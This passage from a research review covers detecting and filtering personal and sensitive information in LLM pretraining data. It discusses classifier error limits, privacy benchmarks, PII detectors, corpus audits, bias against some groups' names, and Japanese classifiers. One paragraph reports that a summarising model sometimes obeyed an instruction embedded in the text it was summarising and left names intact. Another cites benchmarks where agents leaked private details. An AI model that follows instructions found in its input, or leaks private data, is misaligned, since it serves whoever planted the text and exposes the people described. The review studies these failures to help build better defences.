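3. The same *x* can occur in different circumstances, some of which make it off limits and some of which do not.

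By the second premise, the classifier has to treat every occurrence of the same words alike. Write *P*(*Y*=1|*x*) for the share of those occurrences that are off limits. If the classifier passes them all, it is wrong about that share. If it flags them all, it is wrong about the remainder, 1 − *P*(*Y*=1|*x*). The best it can do is to choose whichever is smaller. Averaged over all the texts in a corpus, this gives

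error ≥ E[min(*P*(*Y*=1|*x*), 1 − *P*(*Y*=1|*x*))],

where E stands for the average. Statisticians call the right-hand side the Bayes error. The third premise guarantees that it is above zero.

Suppose a sentence about a diagnosis appears ten times in a crawl, seven times in the subjects' own blogs and three times in leaked files, so *P*(*Y*=1|*x*) is 0.3. A classifier that passes the sentence makes three mistakes in ten, one that flags it makes seven, and one that tosses a coin makes five on average. Three in ten is therefore the lowest expected error rate for any classifier that uses only the words, however large it is and however many labelled examples it learned from. If the pipeline also kept the web addresses, and the leaked files were all on one known site, the error could fall to zero.

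Filtering can still be useful, because the limit gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. A developer may think that keeping a leaked file is worse than losing a blog post. If it is more than 7/3 (about 2.3) times as bad, the right choice is to flag all ten, which gives 100% recall and 30% precision.

A rule can also have a low overall error rate and still miss most of the pages that are off limits. Suppose that 1% of the pages in a corpus are ambiguous in this way, with 30% of them off limits, and that another 0.2% of pages are off limits and easy to recognise. The most accurate rule passes all the ambiguous pages and is wrong about only 0.3% of the corpus. But 0.5% of the corpus is off limits and the rule finds only 0.2%, so its recall is 40%.

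*Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (Telkamp and Hulsebos, 2025) defines the task as estimating the probability that a value is sensitive, given context from both inside and outside the document. For instance, a hospital's coordinates may be harmless to publish in a peaceful region but dangerous in a war zone.

One test of how much outside context helps used 23 tables of humanitarian data, nine of which contained something sensitive. Without any outside rules, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, flagged all nine with a precision of 47%. When the prompt included the data-sharing rules for the country concerned, it still flagged all nine, and its precision rose to 69%, or about four false alarms instead of ten. Other models gained less. The precision of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell slightly, from 53% to 50%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B became more precise but missed two of the nine sensitive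 tables. With so few tables, a couple of changed answers move these percentages a lot. Still, GPT-4o-mini's improvement is what we would expect if sensitivity depends partly on context, since the tables were the same and only the information about their circumstances had changed.

### How much the words give away

The argument shows that there is a limit but not how high it is. Whole pages are much less ambiguous than single sentences because the words often give clues to their source. "Thank you for referring Mrs Ingrid Solberg" shows that one doctor is writing to another, and few patients publish such letters. If nearly all of those in a crawl are there without the patient's agreement, *P*(*Y*=1|*x*) is close to 1 and the classifier will seldom be wrong.

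Telkamp and Hulsebos found some support for this in a second experiment, on 66 tables with 2,061 columns. Two widely used detectors, from Google and Microsoft, treat every address as sensitive. A language model that first finds the addresses and then processes the rest of the table can often tell a person's address from an organisation's. For Qwen3 14B, adding the second step raised precision from 57% to 73%, while recall fell only from 97% to 94%.

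Legal documents allow a more demanding test, because judges and officials have already decided what to hide in them. For *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) collected about 256 gigabytes of mostly American legal and administrative text from 35 sources. They wanted to see whether a program could learn privacy rules from those decisions.

Henderson and colleagues began with decisions from the Board of Immigration Appeals, which prints some applicants' full names and refers to others by initials. They split the decisions into paragraphs, masked the words that referred to the applicant, and trained a small language model to predict whether each paragraph should use a pseudonym. The model reached an F1 of about 80%.

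To see what the model had learned, they gave it short biographies of other people, with names removed, and added one sentence to each. A sentence about seeking asylum or having suffered torture made the model more likely to recommend a pseudonym, while one about a criminal offence made it less likely. This broadly matches federal regulations, which restrict disclosing asylum information but allow it when a criminal proceeding is involved. The model never received the regulations, so it must have picked up the pattern from the text.

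This is good evidence that words can reveal a lot about which norm applies. But an F1 of 80% is less impressive than it looks, because flagging every paragraph would score 67% if half of them came from cases with pseudonyms. The paragraphs also came from a single board working under one set of regulations, so most of the circumstances that vary across the web were constant. The remaining errors do not measure the limit of what words can reveal, because some may come from paragraphs that nobody could have classified and others from the weakness of a small model.

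The second test used "Jane Doe", the name that American courts give to some litigants whose identity they protect, for example in harassment suits. Henderson and colleagues took about 500 paragraphs containing "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe" and made 100 versions of each sentence with ordinary names, chosen according to how common they were in the 1990 census. They measured how much higher two language models scored "Jane Doe" than the ordinary names. The gap was about three points larger for a model trained on the Pile of Law than for a standard model. The legal model was slightly biased towards "Jane Doe" in all contexts, but the difference remained after the team allowed for that. So training on legal text seems to teach a model something about when courts hide a name. But the test gives no error rate, so we can't tell much from it about how well a filter built this way would work.

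The third test used a tool outside the setting it was made for. HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, protects details such as dates and doctors' names in patients' records. Henderson and colleagues ran a leading tool for removing these details on disability decisions from the Board of Veterans' Appeals and the Employees' Compensation Appeals Board, two federal bodies that HIPAA does not bind. The tool flagged nearly every decision. It found dates in 99% of them, and names of medical facilities in 96% of the veterans' decisions and 100% of the compensation decisions.

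Doctors' names appeared in about 26% of the compensation decisions but 0.36% of the veterans' decisions. Henderson and colleagues suggest that fraud by doctors is more common in compensation schemes, so the public has more interest in knowing who the doctors are. Even if the tool correctly identified a string as a doctor's name, that did not show whether the name should appear in the decision.

Toxicity filters had similar trouble with Supreme Court opinions. Henderson and colleagues scored sentences with four tools, and the table shows the probability of toxicity each tool assigned to passages from three cases.

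| Passage | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott* (1857): denies citizenship to descendants of enslaved Africans | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Loving* (1967): describes a ban on interracial marriage, which the Court then struck down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Hunter* (1969): "The majority needs no protection against discrimination" | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

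All four tools gave the passage from *Loving* a higher toxicity score than the one from *Dred Scott*, which Henderson and colleagues describe as the most notoriously racist decision in American history. With three of the tools, a filter that removed everything scoring above 0.5 would delete the passage from *Loving* and keep the one from *Dred Scott*. The share of sentences rated toxic in civil rights cases also rose steeply between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was ending legal segregation, probably because judges quoted racist laws to strike them down.

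Adding more surrounding text did not reliably solve the problem. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The toxicity score dropped by 55 to 57 percentage points. Some of that drop may be correct, because the added sentences can show that a judge is quoting somebody else. But the team also found passages that were still plainly toxic in context and got a low score. The words may well contain evidence about their setting that a given classifier cannot use.

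### When somebody states the circumstances

If missing circumstances are the main obstacle, a language model should do better once a prompt supplies them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *PrivaCI-Bench*, tested this with 6,351 cases. Each describes what information passed between whom, and the model has to decide whether a law permits it, prohibits it or does not apply. The cases involve HIPAA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act and a mixture of American laws in 70 cases from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). These are the accuracies when the models answered directly:

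| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | EU AI Act | ACLU cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.0% | 80.8% | 73.8% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 72.9% | 65.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 70.1% | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.3% | 77.6% | 61.3% | 66.2% |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The scores in the GDPR column may overstate the models' ability, because all the real GDPR cases in the set are violations, while the permitted ones come from company privacy policies and invented stories. A model could get many of these cases right by recognising the kind of document.

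Li and colleagues also gave three of the smaller models a list of the contextual integrity parameters for each case. This raised their accuracy, especially on the HIPAA and ACLU cases, and adding the relevant legal text raised it further. When the models had to search for the legal text, the results were much less consistent. On GDPR cases, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 72% to 43%, and Li and colleagues attribute such losses to searches that returned irrelevant rules. Models therefore benefit from having the right circumstances and rule, but a pretraining pipeline usually has neither.

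Later work suggests that models are good at applying written privacy rules. *AgentCIScope* (2026) used a language model to judge whether AI agents had leaked protected details while carrying out tasks. The judge agreed with human annotators on 92.0% of 50 tasks and on 95.5% of 157 separate details. With only 50 tasks, the true task-level agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. *AgentCIScope* attributes the high agreement largely to clear "privacy contracts", which told the judge what the agent had to protect.

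Models do worse when they have to act appropriately themselves. *IDP-Bench* (2026) reports that on an earlier benchmark, PrivacyLens, leading 2024 models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions and often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a question about it. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), larger models and longer reasoning have not solved the problem for agents that work with company documents.

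### How far people agree

All these scores measure agreement with human labels or with the law, so they are only as meaningful as those standards. *CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark of workplace scenarios, had employees judge whether sharing particular information was appropriate. Although they had all completed the same corporate privacy training and a tutorial on contextual integrity, their individual agreement with the benchmark's labels ranged from 82.5% to 95.0%. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) had five raters with PhD-level education judge what a model should do when privacy conflicted with other norms. Models came relatively close to the majority on items where the raters strongly agreed, but still performed considerably worse than humans.

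*Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people's views of what violates privacy vary with their experiences and preferences. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), several language models judged whether an agent's response had leaked too much. They agreed with one another much more after seeing how human annotators had judged a different response to the same task. Without such examples, each model seems to have applied a somewhat different standard.

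This disagreement would limit a classifier even if no circumstances were missing. If one informed person in ten objects to a use that everybody fully understands, no classifier can match more than nine in ten of their judgements. Better records would reduce only the disagreements that arise because people imagine different senders, recipients or conditions, which Nissenbaum's survey evidence suggests often happens.

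Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, object that most such tests do not measure contextual integrity at all. They checked nine studies of language models against four principles that they draw from Nissenbaum's work:

| Principle | Studies that follow it |
|---|---|
| Privacy is the appropriate flow of information | 1 of 9 |
| Appropriate flows conform to privacy norms | 0 of 9 |
| Five parameters define a flow | 7 of 9 |
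| The norms themselves need ethical assessment | 0 of 9 |

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that most of the studies count leaks of "sensitive" data or breaches of a rule, which are older ideas of privacy with new labels. Researchers also use laws or survey answers in place of norms, but either can differ from the norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Patients may dislike it when doctors report certain diseases to the authorities, though the practice serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu add that language models often change their answers when somebody rewords a question or reorders the options, and that none of the nine studies controlled for either.

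The charge is fair about what the scores mean. A model that does well on PrivaCI-Bench can recall some privacy law and apply it to a described case. Li and colleagues accept that laws cannot capture every privacy norm, and say that they did not test how sensitive the models were to the wording of prompts. They defend the law as a minimum standard because full agreement on unwritten norms across regions and cultures is unlikely. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu think the claims made in existing studies go beyond what was tested, but they do not regard the studies as worthless. They propose that researchers, governments and companies should deliberate about new flows of information. That may be the right way to decide whether training on forum posts is acceptable, but a benchmark cannot include the outcome until the debate has taken place.

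*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) reviews 31 papers on protecting the prompts that people type into chatbots. More than three-quarters proposed a single method for all uses, although somebody planning a marathon and somebody summarising confidential company reports need different protection. Ganesh and colleagues recommend building and testing tools for particular applications. A pretraining filter has a harder task because it has to cover every setting on the web and, unlike a chatbot, has no user who can explain the circumstances.

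Some rules vary so little between settings that the words alone are nearly enough to apply them. Henderson and colleagues compared courts and agencies in the United States, Germany, China and Canada, and found that virtually all protect the identities of minors and that none normally publishes dates of birth, identity numbers or financial account numbers. US federal courts keep dates of birth out of public filings even when the date is already public elsewhere. Henderson and colleagues suggest that developers remove these details everywhere and treat the US court rules as a minimum. Developers who go further have to choose between legal traditions. American, Canadian and Chinese courts generally name the parties in ordinary civil cases, but German courts do not, so a developer who removes every litigant's name follows German practice and gives up the openness that the other three systems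 prefer.

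## How well do detectors find personal identifiers?

A developer can remove identity numbers and bank details without knowing much about where a page came from, but has to find them first. Detectors find email addresses and phone numbers fairly reliably, but they miss many names and raise many false alarms over other numbers. Their scores vary widely between tests, partly because test designers disagree about what counts as personal.

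### Three ways to read one sentence

Suppose a crawled page contains the sentence "Tom Reyes paid by card, 4111 1111 1111 1111." The sentence has two identifiers, a name and a card number.

The oldest method is the pattern rule. A programmer writes down the shape of an identifier, here a 4 followed by fifteen digits, and a program searches for strings with that shape. Order numbers can have the same shape, so the rule may also apply a checksum, a calculation that the digits of a genuine number must satisfy. Card numbers use the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. In this number the doubled digits come to 22 and the others to 8. The total of 30 is a multiple of ten, so the number passes, as would one in ten random strings. The rule may also look for nearby context words such as "card"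 or "payment". Pattern rules can't find the name Tom Reyes, because names have no fixed shape.

Named-entity recognition can find Tom Reyes's name. A model learns to mark persons, places and organisations in new text from a large set of sentences in which people have already marked them. It would probably label "Tom Reyes" as a person, partly because the subject of "paid" is usually a person. Presidio, an open-source tool from Microsoft, combines a name recogniser with pattern rules, so it should find both identifiers. But Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025) point out in *SPY* that such tools label every entity of a given type. Presidio would treat the name of Microsoft's chief executive the same way as Tom Reyes's.

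The third method is a token classifier trained specifically on personal details. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one. The filter gives each token 33 scores. One is for text that is not personal. The other 32 cover eight categories, including private people, private addresses, account numbers and passwords, with four scores for each. These show whether the token begins, continues or ends an identifier, or is a whole identifier by itself. "Tom" should score highest as the beginning of a private person and "Reyes" as the end. A second step then picks the best valid sequence of labels for the whole text, so a name cannot end before it begins. Users can adjust this step to mark more or less text.

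OpenAI's model labels text token by token, as many name recognisers do. It differs mainly in its training labels, which taught it to mark private people but not public ones.

### The cost of scanning a corpus

Pattern rules take very little computing power. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) ranks the tools Uppala tested by how much computing power they need. In this ranking, Presidio needs the least because it runs on ordinary processors, followed by small name recognisers, Privacy Filter and then large language models. Uppala based the ranking on how the tools are built and did not measure their speed.

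Hsu and Berlin (2026) measured detector speed in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*. On one graphics chip, Privacy Filter processed about 6 chat inputs a second, and their own detector, which has 141 million parameters, processed about 60. Hsu and Berlin work at Cisco, and the comparison may favour the detector they built. The *Olmo 3* pipeline had 9.7 billion web documents left after it removed duplicates. If each document took as long as a chat input, 512 such chips would need about 36 days at the slower speed and just under four at the faster one. A large developer could afford either, but a university group might have to settle for pattern rules.

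### Two audits of real corpora

Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, made an early attempt to count identifiers in training data. They first sorted personal information into six classes:

- characteristics from birth, such as nationality
- characteristics that develop during life, such as immunisation status
- membership of groups, such as a sports team
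- strings of characters, such as card numbers
- records, such as health files
- details of a situation, such as a time and place

They also defined four levels of risk, ranging from a detail that applies to a large group of people to one that identifies a single person and reveals something sensitive about them.

They then searched for names and seven kinds of number or address in C4 and in the Pile, a collection of 22 English datasets. Presidio flagged 1.48 billion items in C4, 97% of them names, and 3.41 billion in the Pile, 96% of them names. A total count of "personal information" in a corpus is therefore mostly a count of names, many of which may belong to politicians, actors or authors. To find out how many detections were correct, the team hand-checked 200 of each type from C4, both for Presidio and for a separate set of pattern rules.

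| Type | Presidio: found in C4 | Presidio: precision | Pattern rules: found in C4 | Pattern rules: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.44 billion | 52% | – | – |
| Phone number | 19.6 million | 95.5% | 22.3 million | 67.5% |
| Email address | 9.1 million | 99% | 8.7 million | 74.5% |
| US bank account | 7.1 million | 0.5% | – | – |
| US social security number | 2.4 million | 0% | 5.3 million | 0% |
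| IP address | 1.9 million | 26% | 1.4 million | 38.5% |
| Credit card | 61,000 | 2.5% | 345,000 | 0.5% |
| International bank account | 4,800 | 98.5% | 54,000 | 7.5% |

In the last row, the pattern rules flagged eleven times as many international bank account numbers as Presidio, but they also picked up book numbers and article codes because they did not apply the checksum. Multiplying each count by its precision gives similar totals of real account numbers, about 4,700 for Presidio and 4,000 for the pattern rules.

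Other false alarms came from property listings and manufacturing parts, and Presidio often labelled a single colon as an IP address. In a sample of 200 strings that Presidio labelled as social security numbers, none was real. But a sample of that size could easily contain no real numbers even if up to about 1.5% of all the strings with that label were real, which would be 35,000 numbers in C4.

Subramani and colleagues also read the 100 documents with the most detections. Thirty-one were lists of mobile phone numbers with their owners' full names, and eight were US voter lists with addresses. About 98% of the documents with detections had six or fewer, so deleting only the obvious lists would leave most of the affected documents in place. They could not measure recall because nobody had marked every identifier in the corpus.

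*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion web images with captions. The dataset's developers filtered out toxic material and supplied software that blurs faces by default, but they did not search the text for identifiers. Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset in April 2025 and used text recognition to read the words in the images. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and birth certificates.

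The team had to confirm each of these by eye because many of the items Presidio flagged were still false alarms. Keywords such as "resume" matched 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed a legible, apparently real résumé or cover letter. The team found a matching person online for 168 of these. They estimate that the full dataset contains 136,000 to 200,000 such documents, and describe this as a lower bound.

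CommonPool's developers blurred faces but never removed passports, so the unblurred faces that remain are a better test of detectors than the passports found there. Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring misses at least 100 million images of real faces. The developers had measured their face detector's recall at about 91%, and missing one face in eleven leaves a huge number exposed in a dataset of billions of images.

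### Privacy Filter on and off its main benchmark

Benchmarks can measure recall because their makers know where the identifiers are, usually from having inserted them. The main benchmark in the Privacy Filter model card is PII-Masking-300k, a set of synthetic texts in six languages from the group AI4Privacy. On this benchmark, Privacy Filter's token-level precision was 0.94 and its recall 0.98, for an F1 of 0.96. When de Bourcy and colleagues required the exact start and end of each identifier to match, F1 was 0.93.

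They also report a token F1 of 0.97 after correcting the benchmark. A language model reviewed the items that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark had not labelled, and the team excluded about 10,000 that the model judged to be personal. Human reviewers agreed with all 100 decisions they checked. The correction is probably fair for the items reviewed, but it could only raise the score, because nobody looked for identifiers that both the filter and the benchmark had missed.

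Privacy Filter relies heavily on clues in the surrounding text. In another synthetic test, de Bourcy and colleagues put a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" before the number, put it after the number, or left it out. The filter found 92% of phone numbers when the phrase came before, 57% when it came after and 32% without it. It relied less on such clues to find names, with recall of 99%, 96% and 89% in the same three conditions. A filter that does very well on full sentences might therefore miss a column of phone numbers on a web page with no text around it.

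Uppala, who is at Florida State University, tested Privacy Filter independently on 32 datasets in 14 languages, without training it further. He also required exact matches. These are some of the F1 scores for English text or, in the first row, for AI4Privacy's mixed-language set:

| Text | Privacy Filter | Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy, synthetic personal details | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Customer support | 0.60 | 0.43 |
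| Nemotron, synthetic personal details | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Financial documents | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Medical consultations | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Legal questions | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| People's names in general text | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on every set of personal details, but its score fell by almost half between the first row and the medical and legal texts. Uppala's first-row figure is also lower than the 0.93 that the model card reports for exact matches on the same collection. The gap may be because he used 2,000 examples, while de Bourcy and colleagues used the whole test set and first removed some labels they considered wrong.

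Scores depended on the type of identifier as much as on the kind of text. In the customer support set, Privacy Filter scored 0.98 on email addresses and 0.92 on phone numbers, but 0.39 on names and 0.30 on addresses. Email addresses look much the same everywhere, whereas names and street addresses vary with local customs.

The language results are harder to interpret. On general text, Privacy Filter's F1 for people's names was 0.40 in English, 0.32 in German, 0.25 in French, 0.05 in Italian, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. The scores are low partly because the test counts every named person, while Privacy Filter is supposed to ignore public figures. But the same is true of the English test, so this can't explain why the Ukrainian score is so much lower.

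Uppala suspects the filter saw too little training text in these scripts. Yet de Bourcy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.90 for Russian, which uses nearly the same alphabet, and 0.88 for Arabic. They tested on synthetic text that they generated to contain personal details. A large set of labelled personal texts in these languages might settle the question, but Uppala says none exists.

A developer with some labelled examples may do better with a smaller model. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on examples from each dataset. It outperformed Privacy Filter after about 500 examples on AI4Privacy, about 1,000 on the medical texts, and 100 on customer support texts in French, German and Spanish. He scored XLM-RoBERTa more leniently than Privacy Filter, accepting partial overlaps as matches, so it may need more examples than these figures suggest. Few developers will label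 examples of each of the thousands of kinds of text in a pretraining corpus.

### What counts as personal?

The medical and legal texts in Uppala's test come from SPY, for which Savkin and colleagues used an unusually narrow definition of personal information that covers only the author's own details. A language model wrote 4,491 medical consultations and 4,197 legal questions, and inserted fake details about the supposed author. It then added names, addresses and phone numbers that belonged to other people or organisations. In one example, Nuria Batista asks for advice about a contract dispute and mentions her client's attorney, Emily Brown. A detector should mark Batista's name but not Brown's.

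Presidio found about 80% of the writers' names in SPY, but its precision was only 17% to 18% because it also marked other people's names. Savkin and colleagues then trained a small model on one subject and tested it on the other, where it reached precision of about 87% and recall of 89% to 93% for names. So a model can learn to tell the writer's details from other people's using the text alone, at least in synthetic text where one language model wrote all the examples. Privacy Filter also learned to do this when De Bourcy and colleagues trained it on a tenth of the training examples, which raised its token F1 on SPY from 0.55 to 0.96.

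SPY's rule would work poorly on a web corpus. A neighbour wrote the invented forum post about Tom Reyes's hepatitis and reveals nothing about himself, so nothing in it would count as personal under SPY's rule. A detector that scored perfectly on SPY would leave the post untouched. Savkin and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset omits information about people close to the author, and advise against using it in real systems.

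Such differences are common. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets and had to map more than 80 kinds of label onto 48 types of identifier. Hsu and Berlin object that renaming labels doesn't change the decisions about which strings receive them. Two datasets may both have a label called "passport number" but apply it to different strings.

To measure this, they wrote detailed definitions of 12 kinds of identifier and had a language model, GPT-5 Mini, relabel two benchmarks using them. By their definition, a card number counts only if the text presents it as one. A number given with "Tom Reyes paid by card" counts, but the same digits after "your order number is" do not.

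One of the benchmarks was a newer AI4Privacy collection. For five kinds of identifier (credit cards, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and tax numbers), between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. In one such example, AI4Privacy had labelled the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number. Words that name the type of identifier, such as "passport", appeared in 54% of the examples that were positive under both sets of labels, but in 0.24% of those that were positive only under the original labels.

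Hsu and Berlin's new labels contain some errors. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the disputed AI4Privacy examples and agreed with the new labels in 68% and 72% of them. Some of the rest were genuine identifiers in national formats, such as a Swiss social security number, that the new labels had missed. Even so, if the two models' judgments are roughly right, about half of the original positives in those five categories are doubtful.

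The examples below show how far the definitions differ.

| Text | Labelled by | Not labelled by |
|---|---|---|
| An attorney's name in somebody else's question | Presidio | SPY |
| A company's phone number | Hsu and Berlin | Privacy Filter |
| An unexplained code, as a passport number | AI4Privacy | Hsu and Berlin |
| An IP address inside a web address | Hsu and Berlin | Nemotron |
| A card number that fails the checksum | Hsu and Berlin | A pattern rule with a checksum |

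These choices can change a detector's score more than a better model would. Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged a given identifier in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chat conversations. They then measured recall by comparing the same detector output with both sets of labels. GLiNER2, a detector from the company Fastino, found 83% of AI4Privacy's passport numbers under the new labels and 20% under the original ones. On Nemotron, a detector from NVIDIA found fewer IP addresses under the new labels, which include those inside web addresses. Its recall fell from 99.5% to 72%.

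A false-positive rate of 0.1% is strict for a chat product but still produces many errors in a crawl. Suppose that one page in 10,000 contains a passport number and a detector finds 90% of them. In a million pages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 1,000, a precision of 8%. That may be acceptable if the pipeline only masks the flagged number, but deleting the whole page would waste much more text.

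### Whose names do detectors miss?

A detector's average recall can hide large differences between groups of people. *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020) reported that name recognisers were more accurate on first names common among white Americans than on other groups' names. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested three tools that mask personal details by putting first names into 32 sentence templates from customer service conversations. It compared names that were about equally common in the US population. The table shows the share of names each tool missed.

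| First names | Amazon | Google | Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 38% | 51% | 29% |
| White, matched to the row above | 25% | 19% | 26% |
| Black | 20% | 18% | 30% |
| White, matched to the row above | 21% | 19% | 20% |

Google's tool missed Asian and Pacific Islander names nearly three times as often as equally common white ones. The results for Black names are less certain, since only 20 met the criteria. In a larger set of New York baby names, which Mansfield and colleagues did not match for frequency, Google's tool missed 56% of Black names and 29% of white ones. A surname helps a lot. All three tools did much better on the full names of members of Congress, missing only 7% to 13%.

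Xiao, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, found similar gaps in longer documents. They inserted names into 100 templates based on real hospital discharge records and tested nine tools, whose overall recall ranged from 63% to 97%. On average, the tools recognised the rarest white names more often than Asian names that were more common. Names that are also ordinary words, such as "An" in An Dizon or "Cleveland" in Cleveland Spikes, were the hardest to recognise. These double meanings do not fully explain the gap between groups, which persisted when Xiao and colleagues compared white, Black and Asian first names that all had a second meaning.

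Training the weakest tool, spaCy, on clinical notes filled with names from all the groups raised its recall from 62% to 95% and shrank the gap between common and rare names by four-fifths. Using only popular names in the same notes raised recall to 74% but made that gap about five times larger than before, which a developer who checked only average recall would have missed.

Large language models recognise far more names, but they make systematic mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium. They put these into short texts where the name could refer to either a person or a thing. One text describes finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site. Adomite is a real surname, one letter away from the mineral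 adamite.

GPT-5 recognised 97% of common American first names in such texts but only 72% of the ambiguous names, including just 12% of those resembling minerals. GPT-5 mini recognised 99.6% of the common names and 86% of the ambiguous ones. Pham and colleagues chose both the names and the texts to be difficult, so ordinary pages should cause fewer errors. Human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a selection of names that the models often missed, which suggests that some of the texts do not contain enough information to identify the names.

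Instructions in the text caused further errors. Pham and colleagues tested the prompts from Clio, an Anthropic system that uses Claude models to summarise user conversations without names or other identifiers. The ambiguous names appeared in 3.9% of summaries. When the user also asked for the name to stay intact "even if it looks like a typo", the rate rose to 18.2%, because the model sometimes followed the request instead of treating it as text to summarise. Web pages often contain instructions to readers, so a pipeline that used a language model to find names could make the same mistake.

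## How well do classifiers find sensitive facts about real people?

To find a sensitive personal fact, a classifier has to find a person, find a fact of a protected kind, and establish that the fact is about that person. A name recogniser can mark "Tom Reyes" in the forum post, but it can't detect that he has hepatitis. Linking the fact to the person is the hardest part. "Tom Reyes said the patient had hepatitis" and "The patient said Tom Reyes had hepatitis" use the same seven words, but only the second is about Reyes's health. On a long page, the name and the illness may also be many paragraphs apart, with other names in between.

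Several research groups report scores above 90% for classifiers they built to find sensitive facts about real people. The one group that ran its classifiers on ordinary web text and read what they flagged found much lower precision.

### Which facts does the law protect?

Most of these classifiers take their categories from law. The EU's list is in Article 9 of the GDPR. Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information has a similar category called special care-required personal information. *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models* (Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara, 2026) lists its 11 items: race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record, harm suffered as the victim of a crime, disability, results of medical tests, medical treatment, criminal proceedings and juvenile protection proceedings. The EU and Japanese lists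 overlap mainly on origin, belief and health.

| Fact about a person | EU, Article 9 | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religious or philosophical beliefs | Yes | Yes |
| Illness or disability | Yes | Yes |
| Trade union membership | Yes | No |
| Sex life or sexual orientation | Yes | No |
| Criminal conviction | Under a separate rule | Yes |
| Having been the victim of a crime | No | Yes |
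| Birth outside marriage | No | Yes |

The Japanese category excludes facts about the dead and mere hints, such as a record that somebody bought a book on religion.

The two laws also treat published facts differently. The GDPR generally prohibits processing the facts on its list, but *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes an exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". Japanese law still protects facts that newspapers or websites have published, and collecting sensitive ones generally requires the person's consent. Minamoto and colleagues found a text reporting that a guitarist had announced he had a tongue tumour. Because he announced it himself, the EU exception might apply, but Japanese law would still protect the fact. In June 2023, the Japanese regulator warned OpenAI to keep such information out of its training data.

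In July 2026, Japan's parliament passed an amendment that lets businesses collect and share personal data without consent for statistics and AI development (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development*, 2026). The exemption covers race, medical history and criminal records, although some opposition parties wanted to leave such data out. It should take effect within two years of the law's promulgation. Developers will then be able to scrape sensitive information without consent if it is already public, though the regulator's detailed rules were still a draft in October (Rijo, *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, 2026). Japanese developers may therefore be allowed to collect many of the facts that Minamoto and colleagues wanted to filter out, but some may still prefer to remove these facts so that a model cannot repeat them.

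### Building a classifier for Japanese web text

Because the law restricts collecting these facts, nobody had published a Japanese dataset of them for training a classifier. Minamoto and colleagues built one under an exception for academic research. They started with 2.61 million texts from a Japanese web corpus, averaging about 2,500 characters, and used a name recogniser to find the 1.06 million that contained a person's name. They searched for names partly because a full name can identify somebody by itself, and partly because Subramani and colleagues had found that nearly all the identifiers Presidio flagged in two English corpora were names.

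Two fairly small language models, Swallow and Gemma, then classified each of these texts in three steps, using separate prompts to check whether the text contained a protected fact, whether a name was associated with that fact, and whether it was the full name of a living person. Swallow flagged 9,220 texts and Gemma 72,262. When the team read 100 texts flagged by each model, 32% of Swallow's and 11% of Gemma's were correct. The team therefore kept only the 2,373 texts that both models had flagged and for which Gemma's reported confidence was at least 0.8. Of these, 55% were correct.

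The team used a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to check the 2,373 texts. They also prompted it to judge whether the named person was the subject of the fact or only connected with it, such as a doctor. This left 1,216 texts, including 65 about sexual orientation or gender identity, which the team labelled separately because Japanese law does not list those topics. Some categories were almost empty, with six texts about social status and one about juvenile protection. The team trained classifiers on the 954 texts in the three largest categories, which were medical history (377), disability (316) and crime (261).

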